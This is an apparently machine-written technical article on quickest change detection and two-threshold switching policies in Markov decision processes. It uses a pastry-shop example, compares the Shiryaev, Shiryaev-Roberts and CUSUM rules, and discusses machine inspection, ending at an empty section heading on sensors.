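# Detecting a change while earning reward: two-threshold switching policies compared with detecting first and re-optimising afterwards

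## The decision problem and how performance is judged

An agent that earns reward from an uncertain process often faces a change in that process at an unknown time. Statisticians study how to detect such changes quickly, and control theorists study how to act well in a process whose rules they know. These aims can conflict, because the actions that earn the most reward may reveal little about whether the change has happened.

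A shopkeeper who stocks few items because demand has been low faces this conflict. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026) point out in *The Data Debt of Stockouts* that a sellout shows that demand reached the stock level, but not how far it exceeded it. The shopkeeper never learns how many later customers left without buying, so a rise in demand is hard to notice. Stocking more would reveal a rise, but would leave goods unsold if demand has stayed low.

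Suppose the item is a pastry that costs 1 to make, sells for 3 and is worthless the next day. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Two pastries are then the best stock and earn 1.9 a day on average. Now suppose that the days with demand for 2 become days with demand for 5, and nothing else changes. Five pastries would earn 3.4 a day, but a shopkeeper who still puts out two goes on recording sales of 0, 1 and 2 in the old proportions, however long the record grows. This is an invisible change: it leaves the outcomes of the earning policy's own actions unaltered, where the earning policy is the one that is optimal if nothing has changed. Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio (2026), in *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times*, describe the general case. When unmet demand is lost, changes that affect only stock levels above the current one stay undetectable until the seller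 tries those levels. (Most real increases would also make sellouts more frequent, so the evidence would be weak rather than absent.)

On half of all days, stocking a third pastry shows the shopkeeper whether demand has risen, because all three sell if it has and only two sell if it has not. On the other days, demand is 0 or 1 and the shopkeeper learns nothing about the change.

The shopkeeper can lose money in three ways:

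- Late detection costs 1.5 a day, the gap between 3.4 and 1.9.
- A false alarm, here a move to five pastries while demand is still low, costs 3.0 a day, because five pastries then lose 1.1 where two would have earned 1.9.
- Probing with a third pastry costs 1.0 a day before the change.

A false alarm causes a greater loss the earlier it comes, so *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) replaces the usual measure, the probability of a false alarm, with the average time by which the alarm precedes the change.

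Two families of rules for such problems compute a detection statistic, a running number that tends to rise once the change has happened. A single-switch rule follows the earning policy until the statistic crosses one threshold, then adopts the new policy for good or learns it from scratch. A two-threshold policy adds a middle range in which it probes for evidence of the change. In the pastry shop, sales with two pastries on the shelf give no evidence of the change, so a single-switch rule can do no better than switch on a guessed date.

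### A decision process that changes once

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step the agent sees the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives an expected reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. The expected reward and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For goods that keep overnight, the state is the stock left at closing time and the action is the order. The pastry shop starts afresh every morning, so it has only one state.

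A policy $\pi$ prescribes an action for each situation. To compare policies over an endless future, the agent weights the reward at step $k$ by $\beta^k$, where the discount factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and sums the weighted rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the expected value of this sum as the expected total undiscounted reward of a process that stops after each step with probability $1-\beta$. A discount factor of 0.99 thus corresponds to a process that lasts 100 steps on average.

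Banerjee, Liu and How (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, add a change. Two models, $M_0$ and $M_1$, share their states and actions but differ in transition probabilities, rewards or both. The process follows $M_0$ until an unknown change point $\Gamma$ and $M_1$ from then on:

$$P(s_{k+1}=s' \mid s_k=s, a_k=a)=\begin{cases}T_0(s,a,s') & k<\Gamma\\ T_1(s,a,s') & k\ge\Gamma.\end{cases}$$

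The earning policy $\pi_0$ is optimal for $M_0$, and the new policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for $M_1$. In this basic version, the agent knows both models but not when the change occurs.

### The oracle

An obvious benchmark is an oracle that is told the change point $\Gamma$ and switches from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ exactly then. Banerjee and colleagues give conditions under which this oracle is close to the best possible policy. They require exact knowledge of $\Gamma$ and a change far enough in the future that planning as if $M_0$ lasted forever loses little reward. They also require that the best attainable future reward under $M_1$, $V_1$, hardly depend on the state at the moment of change, meaning that $|V_1(x)-V_1(y)|\le\delta$ for all states $x$ and $y$ and some small $\delta$.

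A warehouse whose deliveries take weeks can violate the last condition. An owner who knew that demand would jump next month would build up stock now, whereas the oracle follows $\pi_0$ until the jump. Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, acknowledge the same limitation in their benchmark, a controller that observes the change as it happens. The controller's first policy ignores the possibility of a change, so it is not strictly optimal even before one occurs. A well-designed policy could in principle beat such an oracle, though not in the pastry shop, where nothing carries over from one day to the next.

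### The hidden model as part of the state

Without an oracle, the agent can treat the current model as a hidden part of the state. Banerjee and colleagues show that this turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and the agent observes only $s$. Under a geometric prior on the change time, $\theta$ moves from 0 to 1 with probability $\rho$ at each step and then stays at 1.

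The agent can condense everything it has seen into a belief $p$, the probability that the change has already happened. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, it first allows for a new change and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\bar p = p+\rho(1-p),\qquad p'=\frac{\bar p\,T_1(s,a,s')}{\bar p\,T_1(s,a,s')+(1-\bar p)\,T_0(s,a,s')}.$$

If sales or rewards carry evidence beyond the next state, their probabilities enter the same ratio. Given the belief and the visible state, no further detail of the past helps the agent. A policy that maximises expected reward over beliefs is the Bayesian optimum. It needs no separate rule for when to probe because, as Kaelbling and colleagues stress, a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and each action is valued for both effects.

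Suppose the change in the pastry shop has a 1% chance of happening each day and $\beta=0.99$. While the shopkeeper puts out two pastries, the belief that demand has risen grows only because time passes. The optimal policy is to wait until this belief reaches about 14%, on day 15, and then put out three pastries a day until a day's sales show whether demand has risen. If it has not, the belief falls to zero and the shopkeeper returns to two pastries and waits again. If it has, the shopkeeper moves to five. This is the pattern of a two-threshold policy. Stocking more in order to learn can also be optimal in less artificial models. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) recounts a 1999 result of Lariviere and Porteus that shows this for a Bayesian manager with one family of demand distributions.

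Larger problems are much harder. Ordinary MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Over an infinite horizon, general POMDPs are undecidable, so no algorithm solves them all. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) proved in *MOMDPs* that finite-horizon planning remains PSPACE-complete even when the agent is uncertain only about which of several known models is true, and the true model never changes. However, their proof lets the number of candidate models grow with the problem, so it does not by itself show that planning is hard with only two models.

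Reported computing times suggest that planning time depends considerably on the number of models. On a bird-conservation problem with two visible states and four models, an exact solver that exploits the visible part of the state took 107 seconds to plan five steps ahead. With 81 visible states and only two models, the same solver planned four steps ahead in 0.6 seconds, while a general exact solver took 704 seconds.

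Most users therefore approximate, and some approximations ignore the value of gathering information. The heuristic QMDP, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes it, treats the environment as fully observable after the current step. Under that assumption the information will arrive anyway, so a probe has no value. In the pastry shop, QMDP would keep two pastries on the shelf until the belief passed two thirds, on day 110, and then switch to five.

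### Four yardsticks

The ranking of policies depends on how performance is measured. The table gives total discounted profit for several ways of running the pastry shop, with $\beta=0.99$ and a 1% daily chance of change. The last column shows the largest shortfall against the oracle over all possible change points.

| Policy | Average under the prior | Change never comes | Change comes at time 1 | Largest regret |
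|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pastries always | 190.0 | 190.0 | 190.0 | 148.5 |
| Three daily until the third sells, then five | 213.4 | 90.0 | 335.5 | 100.0 |
| Three on a random tenth of days until the third sells, then five | 247.5 | 180.0 | 314.3 | 24.2 |
| Bayesian optimum | 253.4 | 178.5 | 317.3 | 21.2 |
| Oracle | 264.6 | 190.0 | 338.5 | 0.0 |

**Expected reward under a prior.** When the agent has a probability distribution for $\Gamma$, it can maximise

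$$\max_\Pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^k R_k(s_k,a_k)\Big],$$

where $\Pi$ is the whole plan of action and $R_k$ is the reward function in force at step $k$. This criterion favours policies that do well for the likely change points, and it lets the agent time its probes. The result is only as good as the prior. A shopkeeper who believes in a 1% daily chance when the truth is 10% will check far too seldom.

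**The worst case over $\Gamma$.** Without a prior, the agent can guard against the least favourable date:

$$\max_\Pi\ \min_\Gamma\ \mathbb{E}_\Gamma\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^k R_k(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) argues that a policy built for the worst of a set of candidate models has a guaranteed minimum performance whichever model is true. But Banerjee and colleagues warn that this worst-case criterion can lead to pessimistic policies, as it does in the pastry shop. If the change never comes, no policy earns more than 190, and two pastries earn 190 whatever happens. Any policy that probes even once has a lower worst case, so the criterion selects a policy that never checks. If a change would make the earning policy ruinous, the worst case is instead an early change, and the criterion favours checking early.

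**Reward after an immediate change, subject to a floor.** Banerjee and colleagues prefer to maximise reward for a change at time 1 while keeping reward above a level $\alpha$ if no change ever comes:

$$\max_\Pi\ \mathbb{E}_1\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^k R_k\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\infty\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^k R_k\Big]\ge\alpha.$$

This favours fast detection within a fixed budget for probes and false alarms. With $\alpha=180$, for example, the random prober qualifies and the Bayesian optimum narrowly fails to. Banerjee and colleagues justify the use of time 1 by noting that many detection algorithms do worst there. The argument holds for rules that keep watching in the same way throughout, but the criterion as written doesn't exclude rules that stop watching. A shopkeeper who puts out three pastries from day 1 until the first decisive day, and never checks again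 after an all-clear, earns 336.5 if the change comes at time 1 and 188.0 if it never comes. Both figures are higher than the random prober's, but this shopkeeper would almost certainly never detect a change on day 100.

**Regret.** Regret is the reward lost relative to a stated benchmark:

$$\text{Reg}(\Pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^k R_k^{\text{oracle}}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^k R_k^{\Pi}\Big].$$

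The agent can average regret over a prior or take its maximum over $\Gamma$. Average regret ranks policies exactly as expected reward does, since the oracle's total is the same for every policy. Maximum regret behaves quite differently from worst-case reward because it counts missed gains as losses. In the table, the shopkeeper who never checks ranks last by maximum regret.

For rules that switch once, at time $\tau$, Dahlin and colleagues reduce regret to two of the losses. If each policy settles quickly into its long-run behaviour and $\beta$ is close to 1, then

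$$\text{Reg}\approx \ell_F\,\mathbb{E}[(\Gamma-\tau)^+]+\ell_D\,\mathbb{E}[(\tau-\Gamma)^+],$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, $\ell_F$ is the loss per step of switching too early and $\ell_D$ the loss per step of switching too late. In the pastry shop these are 3.0 and 1.5. The formula has no term for probing because their controller never probes. A policy that does would add the cost of its probes.

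Studies use different benchmarks, so their regret figures are not always comparable. Amiri and colleagues add up, without discounting, the difference in long-run average cost between the chosen target stock level and the best one for current demand. Chen and colleagues study a setting with no change, and their benchmark is the best ordering rule for someone who knows the demand distribution. In their opening example, the sales log fits two demand patterns for which the best orders are opposite. Either order may therefore have an expected cost 0.25 above the best, and more records of the same kind cannot remove that regret.

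Discounting tilts all of these totals towards the period before the change, simply because that period comes first. A loss at the moment of change counts only $\beta^\Gamma$ as much as the same loss at the start. Under the geometric prior, the average share of total weight that falls after the change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta^\Gamma]=\frac{\rho\beta}{1-(1-\rho)\beta}.$$

With $\rho=0.01$ this is 91% for $\beta=0.999$, 50% for $\beta=0.99$ and 8% for $\beta=0.9$. When the discount factor is small, false alarms and early probes therefore reduce the total discounted reward a lot and late detection reduces it little, so a comparison that uses a small discount factor will show little benefit from better detection. In the pastry shop example, the Bayesian optimum earns a third more than the policy of always choosing two pastries when $\beta=0.99$, but less than 1% more when $\beta=0.9$.

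## Shiryaev, Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM: three rules for detecting a change

An agent that switches policies on evidence needs a number that measures the evidence and a level at which to act on it. Statisticians first developed the three standard rules for this in a setting without rewards or actions. Independent observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ arrive one at a time, following a known distribution $f_0$ before the change point $\Gamma$ and another known distribution $f_1$ from $\Gamma$ on. After each one, the observer either declares a change or waits for the next observation.

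### The evidence in one observation

The likelihood ratio of an observation $x$ is

$$L(x)=\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

the number of times more probable $x$ is after the change than before it. Suppose that 20% of the visitors to a shop buy something, and that this share may rise to 50%. A purchase then has $L=0.5/0.2=2.5$, and a visit without a purchase has $L=0.5/0.8=0.625$. For independent observations the ratios multiply, so two purchases and one visit without a purchase are together 3.9 times more probable after the change.

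Logarithms turn these products into sums. A purchase adds 0.92 to the sum and a visit without one subtracts 0.47. The average of $\log L$ after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$:

$$D(f_1\|f_0)=\sum_x f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}=0.5\times0.92-0.5\times0.47\approx0.22.$$

After the change, the average of $\log L$ is the information rate $I$, the average evidence from each observation, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Before the change, the average is $-D(f_0\|f_1)$, which here is $0.2\times0.92-0.8\times0.47\approx-0.19$. The running sum of $\log L$ therefore tends to fall until the change and rise after it.

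In their survey *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) assume that the divergence is positive and finite. The pastry shop can violate either condition. With two pastries on the shelf, every outcome has $L=1$, so the divergence is zero. With three, a sellout has an infinite $L$ because it cannot happen before the change.

### Shiryaev's rule

In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved the problem for a geometric prior with rate $\rho$. The rule tracks the belief $p_n$ that the change has happened by step $n$, which is easier to handle as odds, $\Lambda_n=p_n/(1-p_n)$. Allowing for a new change before the next observation turns the odds into

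$$\frac{p_n+\rho(1-p_n)}{(1-\rho)(1-p_n)}=\frac{\Lambda_n+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the observation then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_{n+1}=\frac{(\Lambda_n+\rho)\,L(X_{n+1})}{1-\rho},\qquad \Lambda_0=0.$$

The Shiryaev rule declares a change as soon as the odds reach a threshold $A$. At that moment the probability that the change has happened is at least $A/(1+A)$, so the probability that the alarm is false is at most $1/(1+A)$. This holds whatever observations led to the alarm, so it also holds on average:

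$$P(\tau<\Gamma)\le\frac{1}{1+A},$$

where $\tau$ is the time of the alarm. A threshold of 99 thus keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 1%. The true figure is usually lower because the odds tend to jump past the threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated normally distributed observations whose mean rises from 0 to 1, with $\rho=0.01$. At a threshold of 99, 0.56% of their alarms were false.

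A single threshold suffices because of how the costs vary with the belief $p$ that a change has occurred. Suppose each step of delay costs 1 and a false alarm costs $\lambda$. Declaring a change then costs $\lambda(1-p)$ on average. Waiting costs $p$ on average for the next step, plus an expected later cost that is concave in $p$. The cost of waiting minus the cost of declaring is therefore concave. It is negative at $p=0$, where an alarm would certainly be false, and equals 1 at $p=1$, where waiting only adds delay. A concave function that starts below zero and ends above it crosses zero exactly once, and the threshold is the value of $p$ where it crosses.

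Papers scale the Shiryaev statistic in different ways. Many use $R_n=\Lambda_n/\rho$ (no relation to the reward $R(s,a)$), which follows

$$R_{n+1}=\frac{(1+R_n)\,L(X_{n+1})}{1-\rho},\qquad R_0=0.$$

A threshold of $A$ for the odds corresponds to $A/\rho$ for $R$. Specialists have confused the odds and $R$. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the recursion for $R$ correctly, but in two other equations they present it as the recursion for the odds. Banerjee and colleagues compute $R$ but compare it with a threshold meant for the odds. With $\rho=0.01$ and a target of 1%, their formula would raise the alarm at $R=99$, when the odds are only 0.99 and the observer's belief in the change is just under 50%.

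### Two rules that need no prior

Often nobody knows $\rho$. Letting it shrink to zero in the recursion for $R$ gives the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic:

$$R_{n+1}=(1+R_n)\,L(X_{n+1}),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad R_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\prod_{i=k}^{n}L(X_i).$$

Each term of the sum compares the hypothesis that the change came at time $k$ with the hypothesis that it has not come at all. The rule adds up the evidence for every possible date and declares a change when the total reaches a threshold $B$. (In this section $B$ is the Shiryaev-Roberts threshold, not the lower threshold of a two-threshold policy.)

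Without a prior, the probability of a false alarm has no definite value, so statisticians use the mean time to a false alarm when no change ever comes, $E_\infty[\tau]$. With no change, $L$ averages 1, so the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic $R_n$ grows by 1 per step on average and $R_n-n$ averages zero. The mean time to a false alarm therefore equals the mean of $R$ at the alarm, which is at least $B$.

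CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is older. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control. It keeps only the date with the strongest evidence, where Shiryaev-Roberts adds up all dates:

$$W_n=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{j\le n}\big[\log L(X_j)+\dots+\log L(X_n)\big]\Big\}.$$

The zero stands for the possibility that no change has happened so far. The statistic follows the recursion

$$W_{n+1}=\max\{0,\;W_n+\log L(X_{n+1})\},\qquad W_0=0.$$

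The CUSUM statistic $W_n$ is a running sum of $\log L$ that resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. The rule declares a change when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$, and its mean time to a false alarm is at least $e^b$.

The next table applies the three rules to twelve visitors to the shop, with $\rho=0.01$. The share of buyers rises from 20% to 50% just before the seventh visitor.

| Visitor | Buys? | Shiryaev odds | Odds divided by ρ | Shiryaev-Roberts | CUSUM |
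|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.006 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 0.010 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.051 | 5.13 | 5.04 | 0.92 |
| 4 | no | 0.039 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 0.45 |
| 5 | no | 0.031 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 0 |
| 6 | no | 0.026 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0 |
| 7 | yes | 0.090 | 9.02 | 8.73 | 0.92 |
| 8 | yes | 0.253 | 25.3 | 24.3 | 1.83 |
| 9 | no | 0.166 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 1.36 |
| 10 | yes | 0.445 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 2.28 |
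| 11 | no | 0.287 | 28.7 | 26.9 | 1.81 |
| 12 | yes | 0.750 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 2.73 |

After the twelfth visitor, the odds that the change has happened are 0.75, or a probability of 43%. Four buyers out of six are noticeable evidence of a change, but far from conclusive when the change had only a 1% chance of happening at each step. CUSUM was last at zero after the sixth visitor, so the change most likely happened at the seventh, which happens to be correct.

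Suppose the thresholds are 99 for the odds, 100 for Shiryaev-Roberts and $\log 100\approx4.6$ for CUSUM, and that every later visitor buys. Shiryaev-Roberts then raises an alarm at the next visitor, CUSUM at the third and Shiryaev at the sixth. These differences come from the thresholds rather than the quality of the rules. The Shiryaev-Roberts threshold gives a mean time to a false alarm between 100 and 253 visitors, because a single purchase cannot lift the statistic from below 100 to more than $101\times2.5$. The guarantee is much looser for CUSUM, whose mean time to a false alarm is about 1,000 visitors. Odds of 99 correspond to an $R$ of 9,900, which is a far stricter standard than either. A fair comparison requires thresholds at which the rules raise false alarms equally often.

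The rules also differ when the observations carry no evidence. If $L=1$ at every step, as with two pastries on the shelf, the Shiryaev odds still rise with time and would reach 99 on day 459. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic rises by 1 a day, so its alarm sounds on day $B$, while CUSUM stays at zero. An agent that faces an invisible change and never probes would therefore switch on a fixed date under the first two rules and never under CUSUM.

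### What each rule optimises exactly

Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay, $E[(\tau-\Gamma)^+]$, among all rules whose false-alarm probability does not exceed a chosen level. This holds exactly at every level, but only if the observations are independent, the distributions are known and the prior is geometric with the correct $\rho$. The threshold must also make the false-alarm probability equal the chosen level exactly, which Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, concede is rarely possible. In the shop, for example, the odds move in jumps, so no threshold matches many of the levels exactly.

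Without a prior, no rule has the shortest delay for every possible change point. Gary Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 to judge a rule by its worst case, subject to a minimum mean time to a false alarm. Write $E_k$ for an average when the change comes at time $k$. Lorden's measure of delay is

$$\sup_{k\ge1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ E_k\big[(\tau-k)^+\mid X_1,\dots,X_{k-1}\big],$$

which takes both the worst date and the worst possible run of observations before it. For CUSUM, the worst run is one that leaves the statistic at zero just as the change arrives. Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this measure as false alarms become rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for every permitted mean time to a false alarm.

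Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure in 1985:

$$\sup_{k\ge1}\ E_k[\tau-k\mid\tau\ge k].$$

Pollak's measure keeps the worst change date but averages over the observations before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee recount an interpretation by Moustakides in which an adversary chooses when the change happens. If the adversary sees the observations, the expected delay is Lorden's measure. If the adversary sees only how the rule performs on average, it is Pollak's. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer Pollak's measure because they find Lorden's too pessimistic. I expect Pollak's to fit better for a changing market or a machine that is wearing out, because the change rarely comes just when the detector's statistic is at its lowest. A competitor who watches the agent's sales is closer to Lorden's adversary.

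The Shiryaev-Roberts rule is exactly optimal for a different goal. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, proved that it minimises the sum of the expected delays over all possible change points,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}E_k[(\tau-k)^+],$$

among rules with at least a given mean time to a false alarm. Their proof starts from Shiryaev's problem with a cost $c$ per step of delay and a cost of 1 for a false alarm. Minimising the expected cost is the same as maximising $P(\tau\ge\Gamma)-c\,E[(\tau-\Gamma)^+]$. Dividing by $\rho$ and letting $\rho$ go to zero turns this into

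$$E_\infty[\tau]-c\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}E_k[(\tau-k)^+],$$

while Shiryaev's optimal rule turns into Shiryaev-Roberts.

Dividing this sum by the mean time between false alarms gives the expected detection delay when an observer restarts the detector after every false alarm and the change comes only after many restarts, as may happen when guarding a computer network. Shiryaev-Roberts therefore detects a distant change faster, on average, than any other rule used in this way. The change must be far off, but the result holds for any frequency of false alarms.

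### What holds only when false alarms are rare

Many other results are asymptotic, holding in the limit as the permitted rate of false alarms goes to zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) distinguish three grades of optimality in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. A rule is first-order optimal if the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay tends to 1. It is second-order optimal if the difference between the two delays stays bounded, and third-order optimal if that difference tends to 0.

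By Pollak's measure, CUSUM is first-order optimal and Shiryaev-Roberts is second-order optimal. Shiryaev-Roberts becomes third-order optimal when its statistic starts at a suitable value above zero. Pollak drew this value at random from the distribution the statistic settles into when there has been neither a change nor an alarm, which makes the expected delay the same for every change point. A well-chosen fixed value also gives third-order optimality and is easier to compute. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report two examples in which the fixed start is exactly optimal and the random start is not, but the general problem was still unsolved in 2011.

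*Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) solves Pollak's minimax problem for independent observations and any finite mean time to a false alarm. Tajer describes a detector by the probability that it is still running after each possible history, which turns the search for the best detector into a series of linear problems. The resulting rules resemble Shiryaev-Roberts, but the amount added at each step and the threshold can vary over time.

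Tajer's solution is a simple formula when observations are yes/no and false alarms are very frequent. In the shop, the formula applies up to a mean time to a false alarm of 5 visitors. At that limit, the best rule declares a change at the first purchase. At a mean time of 4 visitors, it also declares a change after a randomly chosen 6.25% of visits without a purchase. In Tajer's own example, where the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the best rule with a mean time to a false alarm of 2 has a worst-case delay of 1.5 observations. No Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a constant threshold gets below 2, whatever its starting value. The gap is much smaller in Tajer's calculations for normally distributed data with a mean time to a false alarm of 10, where it is at most about 2% against the best fixed starting value. An agent that can tolerate only rare false alarms therefore loses little by using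 the classical rules.

| Rule | Measure of delay | Limit on false alarms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev | Average under a geometric prior | Probability | Exactly optimal |
| CUSUM | Lorden's worst case | Mean time | Exactly optimal |
| CUSUM | Pollak's worst case | Mean time | First-order optimal |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | Sum over all change points | Mean time | Exactly optimal |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | Pollak's worst case | Mean time | Second-order optimal |

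### The delay law

All three rules obey the same approximate law. After the change, the logarithm of the evidence rises by $I$ per step on average, and it must climb to a threshold of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted level of false alarms. Hence

$$\text{detection delay}\approx\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

For CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, $\varepsilon$ is the false-alarm rate, which is 1 divided by the mean time to a false alarm. Tze Leung Lai proved that no rule can beat this delay to first order, even by Pollak's milder measure. For Shiryaev's rule, $\varepsilon$ is the false-alarm probability, and the prior adds a little evidence at every step:

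$$E[(\tau-\Gamma)^+]\approx\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{I+|\log(1-\rho)|}.$$

In the shop, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, this gives $4.61/(0.223+0.010)\approx20$ visitors. Cutting the false-alarm probability tenfold, to 0.1%, adds about 10 visitors, while halving the information rate nearly doubles the delay. More informative observations therefore speed up detection far more than a slightly lower threshold does.

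The prior matters most when observations carry little information. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* cites a result that CUSUM's average delay under a geometric prior exceeds the best possible by a factor that depends on the prior. The two formulas above give this factor as $1+|\log(1-\rho)|/I$. In the shop, CUSUM's delay is less than 5% longer than the best possible, but with an information rate of 0.01 nats it would be twice the best possible.

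The law holds in the limit, and at ordinary false-alarm levels it can be quite inaccurate. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulation with a threshold of 99, the average delay was 13.9 steps, whereas the law gives about 9 or 10. In the shop, the true average is nearly 30 visitors rather than 20. The law includes only the time the odds take to rise from even to 99, but the odds are usually only a few percent when the change arrives and must first rise to even. This extra time stays roughly constant as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so it still adds to the delay even though its effect on the ratio vanishes in the limit.

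The law can also overestimate the delay. With its threshold at $\log 100$, CUSUM detects a change that is present from the first visitor after about 19 more visitors. Its actual false-alarm rate is about 1 in 1,000, and for that rate the law predicts a delay of 31 visitors. The law is therefore useful for comparing sources of information, but setting a threshold requires simulation or a more precise formula.

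### Unknown distributions and Markov data

Every rule so far requires both $f_0$ and $f_1$. An observer can often estimate $f_0$ from past records, but may know only that $f_1$ belongs to some family of distributions. The observer can then compute CUSUM with whichever member of the family fits the recent data best, or average the likelihood ratio over the family. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that both methods can achieve the same delay law as when $f_1$ is known. Both need more computation, because neither statistic generally has a simple recursion, so the observer must keep past observations, or at least a window of recent ones.

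In a Markov decision process the observations are not independent, because each new state depends on the previous one. The likelihood ratio of a transition is

$$L=\frac{T_1(s,a,s')}{T_0(s,a,s')},$$

and the three recursions still work with it. The information rate, however, is no longer the average of a single fixed distribution. It becomes a long-run average,

$$I_\pi=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\frac{T_1(s_{k-1},a_{k-1},s_k)}{T_0(s_{k-1},a_{k-1},s_k)},$$

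computed after the change. Banerjee and colleagues add the subscript because the rate depends on the policy $\pi$ that chooses the actions.

Suppose the shop has busy and quiet weeks, and the change affects only visitors in busy weeks. If half of all visitors come in busy weeks, the long-run information rate falls from 0.22 to 0.11 nats per visitor. A change at the start of a busy week produces evidence at the full rate immediately, but a change at the start of a quiet week produces none until the week ends. With the same belief, waiting for the next few visitors may therefore be worthwhile in a busy week but only add delay in a quiet one. Since the best decision depends on more than the belief, the best threshold can differ between busy and quiet weeks, and the proof that one fixed threshold is exactly optimal fails.

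For dependent data, the remaining optimality guarantees are asymptotic. Lai showed for CUSUM, and Tartakovsky and Veeravalli showed for Shiryaev's rule, that the delay law still holds and the rules remain first-order optimal if the average evidence converges to $I$ quickly enough. A process that can stay in uninformative states for very long may violate this condition. The mean time to a false alarm also becomes a less reliable measure of risk. For independent data, the waiting time for a false alarm is nearly exponential when alarms are rare, so its mean describes the risk at every moment. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky warn that this need not hold for dependent data, where false alarms may cluster in certain periods. They suggest instead limiting the probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length.

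## Machine inspection and costly sensors: where two thresholds are optimal

The trade-off between earning and checking is simplest when an observation uses money or energy but does not affect the process, as when an inspector charges a fee or a sensor drains its battery. The earning policy is then to save that money or energy by not observing, and the probing policy is to observe. The results in favour of two thresholds are strongest in this setting, though even here two thresholds are not always optimal.

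### A machine that may be out of order

M. A. Girshick and Herman Rubin posed an early version of the problem in 1952, in *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model*. A machine starts in good order, breaks at each step with a fixed probability and then stays broken until someone repairs it. At each step, the owner can run it without inspection, inspect it or repair it. It seems natural to run the machine while the belief $p$ that it is broken is low, inspect it when $p$ is intermediate and repair it when $p$ is high. This policy would have two thresholds, with repair taking the place of the new policy.

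Sheldon Ross showed in *Quality Control under Markovian Deterioration* (1971) that this ordering can fail. The optimal policy can divide the beliefs into as many as four regions, in the order run, inspect, run, repair.

A small example shows how the extra region arises. Suppose a machine breaks on 20% of nights, and a day of running it broken costs 100 in defects that come to light only much later. A repair costs 200. An inspection costs 64 and shows for certain whether the machine is broken, in which case the owner repairs it at once. The policy with the lowest average cost per day is then:

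| Belief that the machine is broken | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 53% | Run |
| 53% to 63% | Inspect |
| 63% to 72% | Run |
| Above 72% | Repair |

When the owner is 70% sure the machine needs repair, an inspection has a 30% chance of avoiding a needless repair. That chance is worth 60, but the inspection costs 64, so inspecting before a repair doesn't pay. Another day of running costs 70 on average, compared with 71.7 for an average day under the best policy, so the owner does slightly better by putting the repair off until tomorrow.

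The second running region makes little practical difference. With a new machine, the belief rises to 20%, 36%, 49% and 59% on successive mornings, and the owner inspects on the fourth. Whatever the inspection shows, the machine is in order afterwards and the belief returns to zero. The second running region therefore matters only to an owner who starts with a machine in doubtful condition, such as a second-hand one. That owner would lose less than 4, and only once, by using the simple ordering. A noisy inspection could leave the belief in the second running region more often.

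### Turning a sensor on and off

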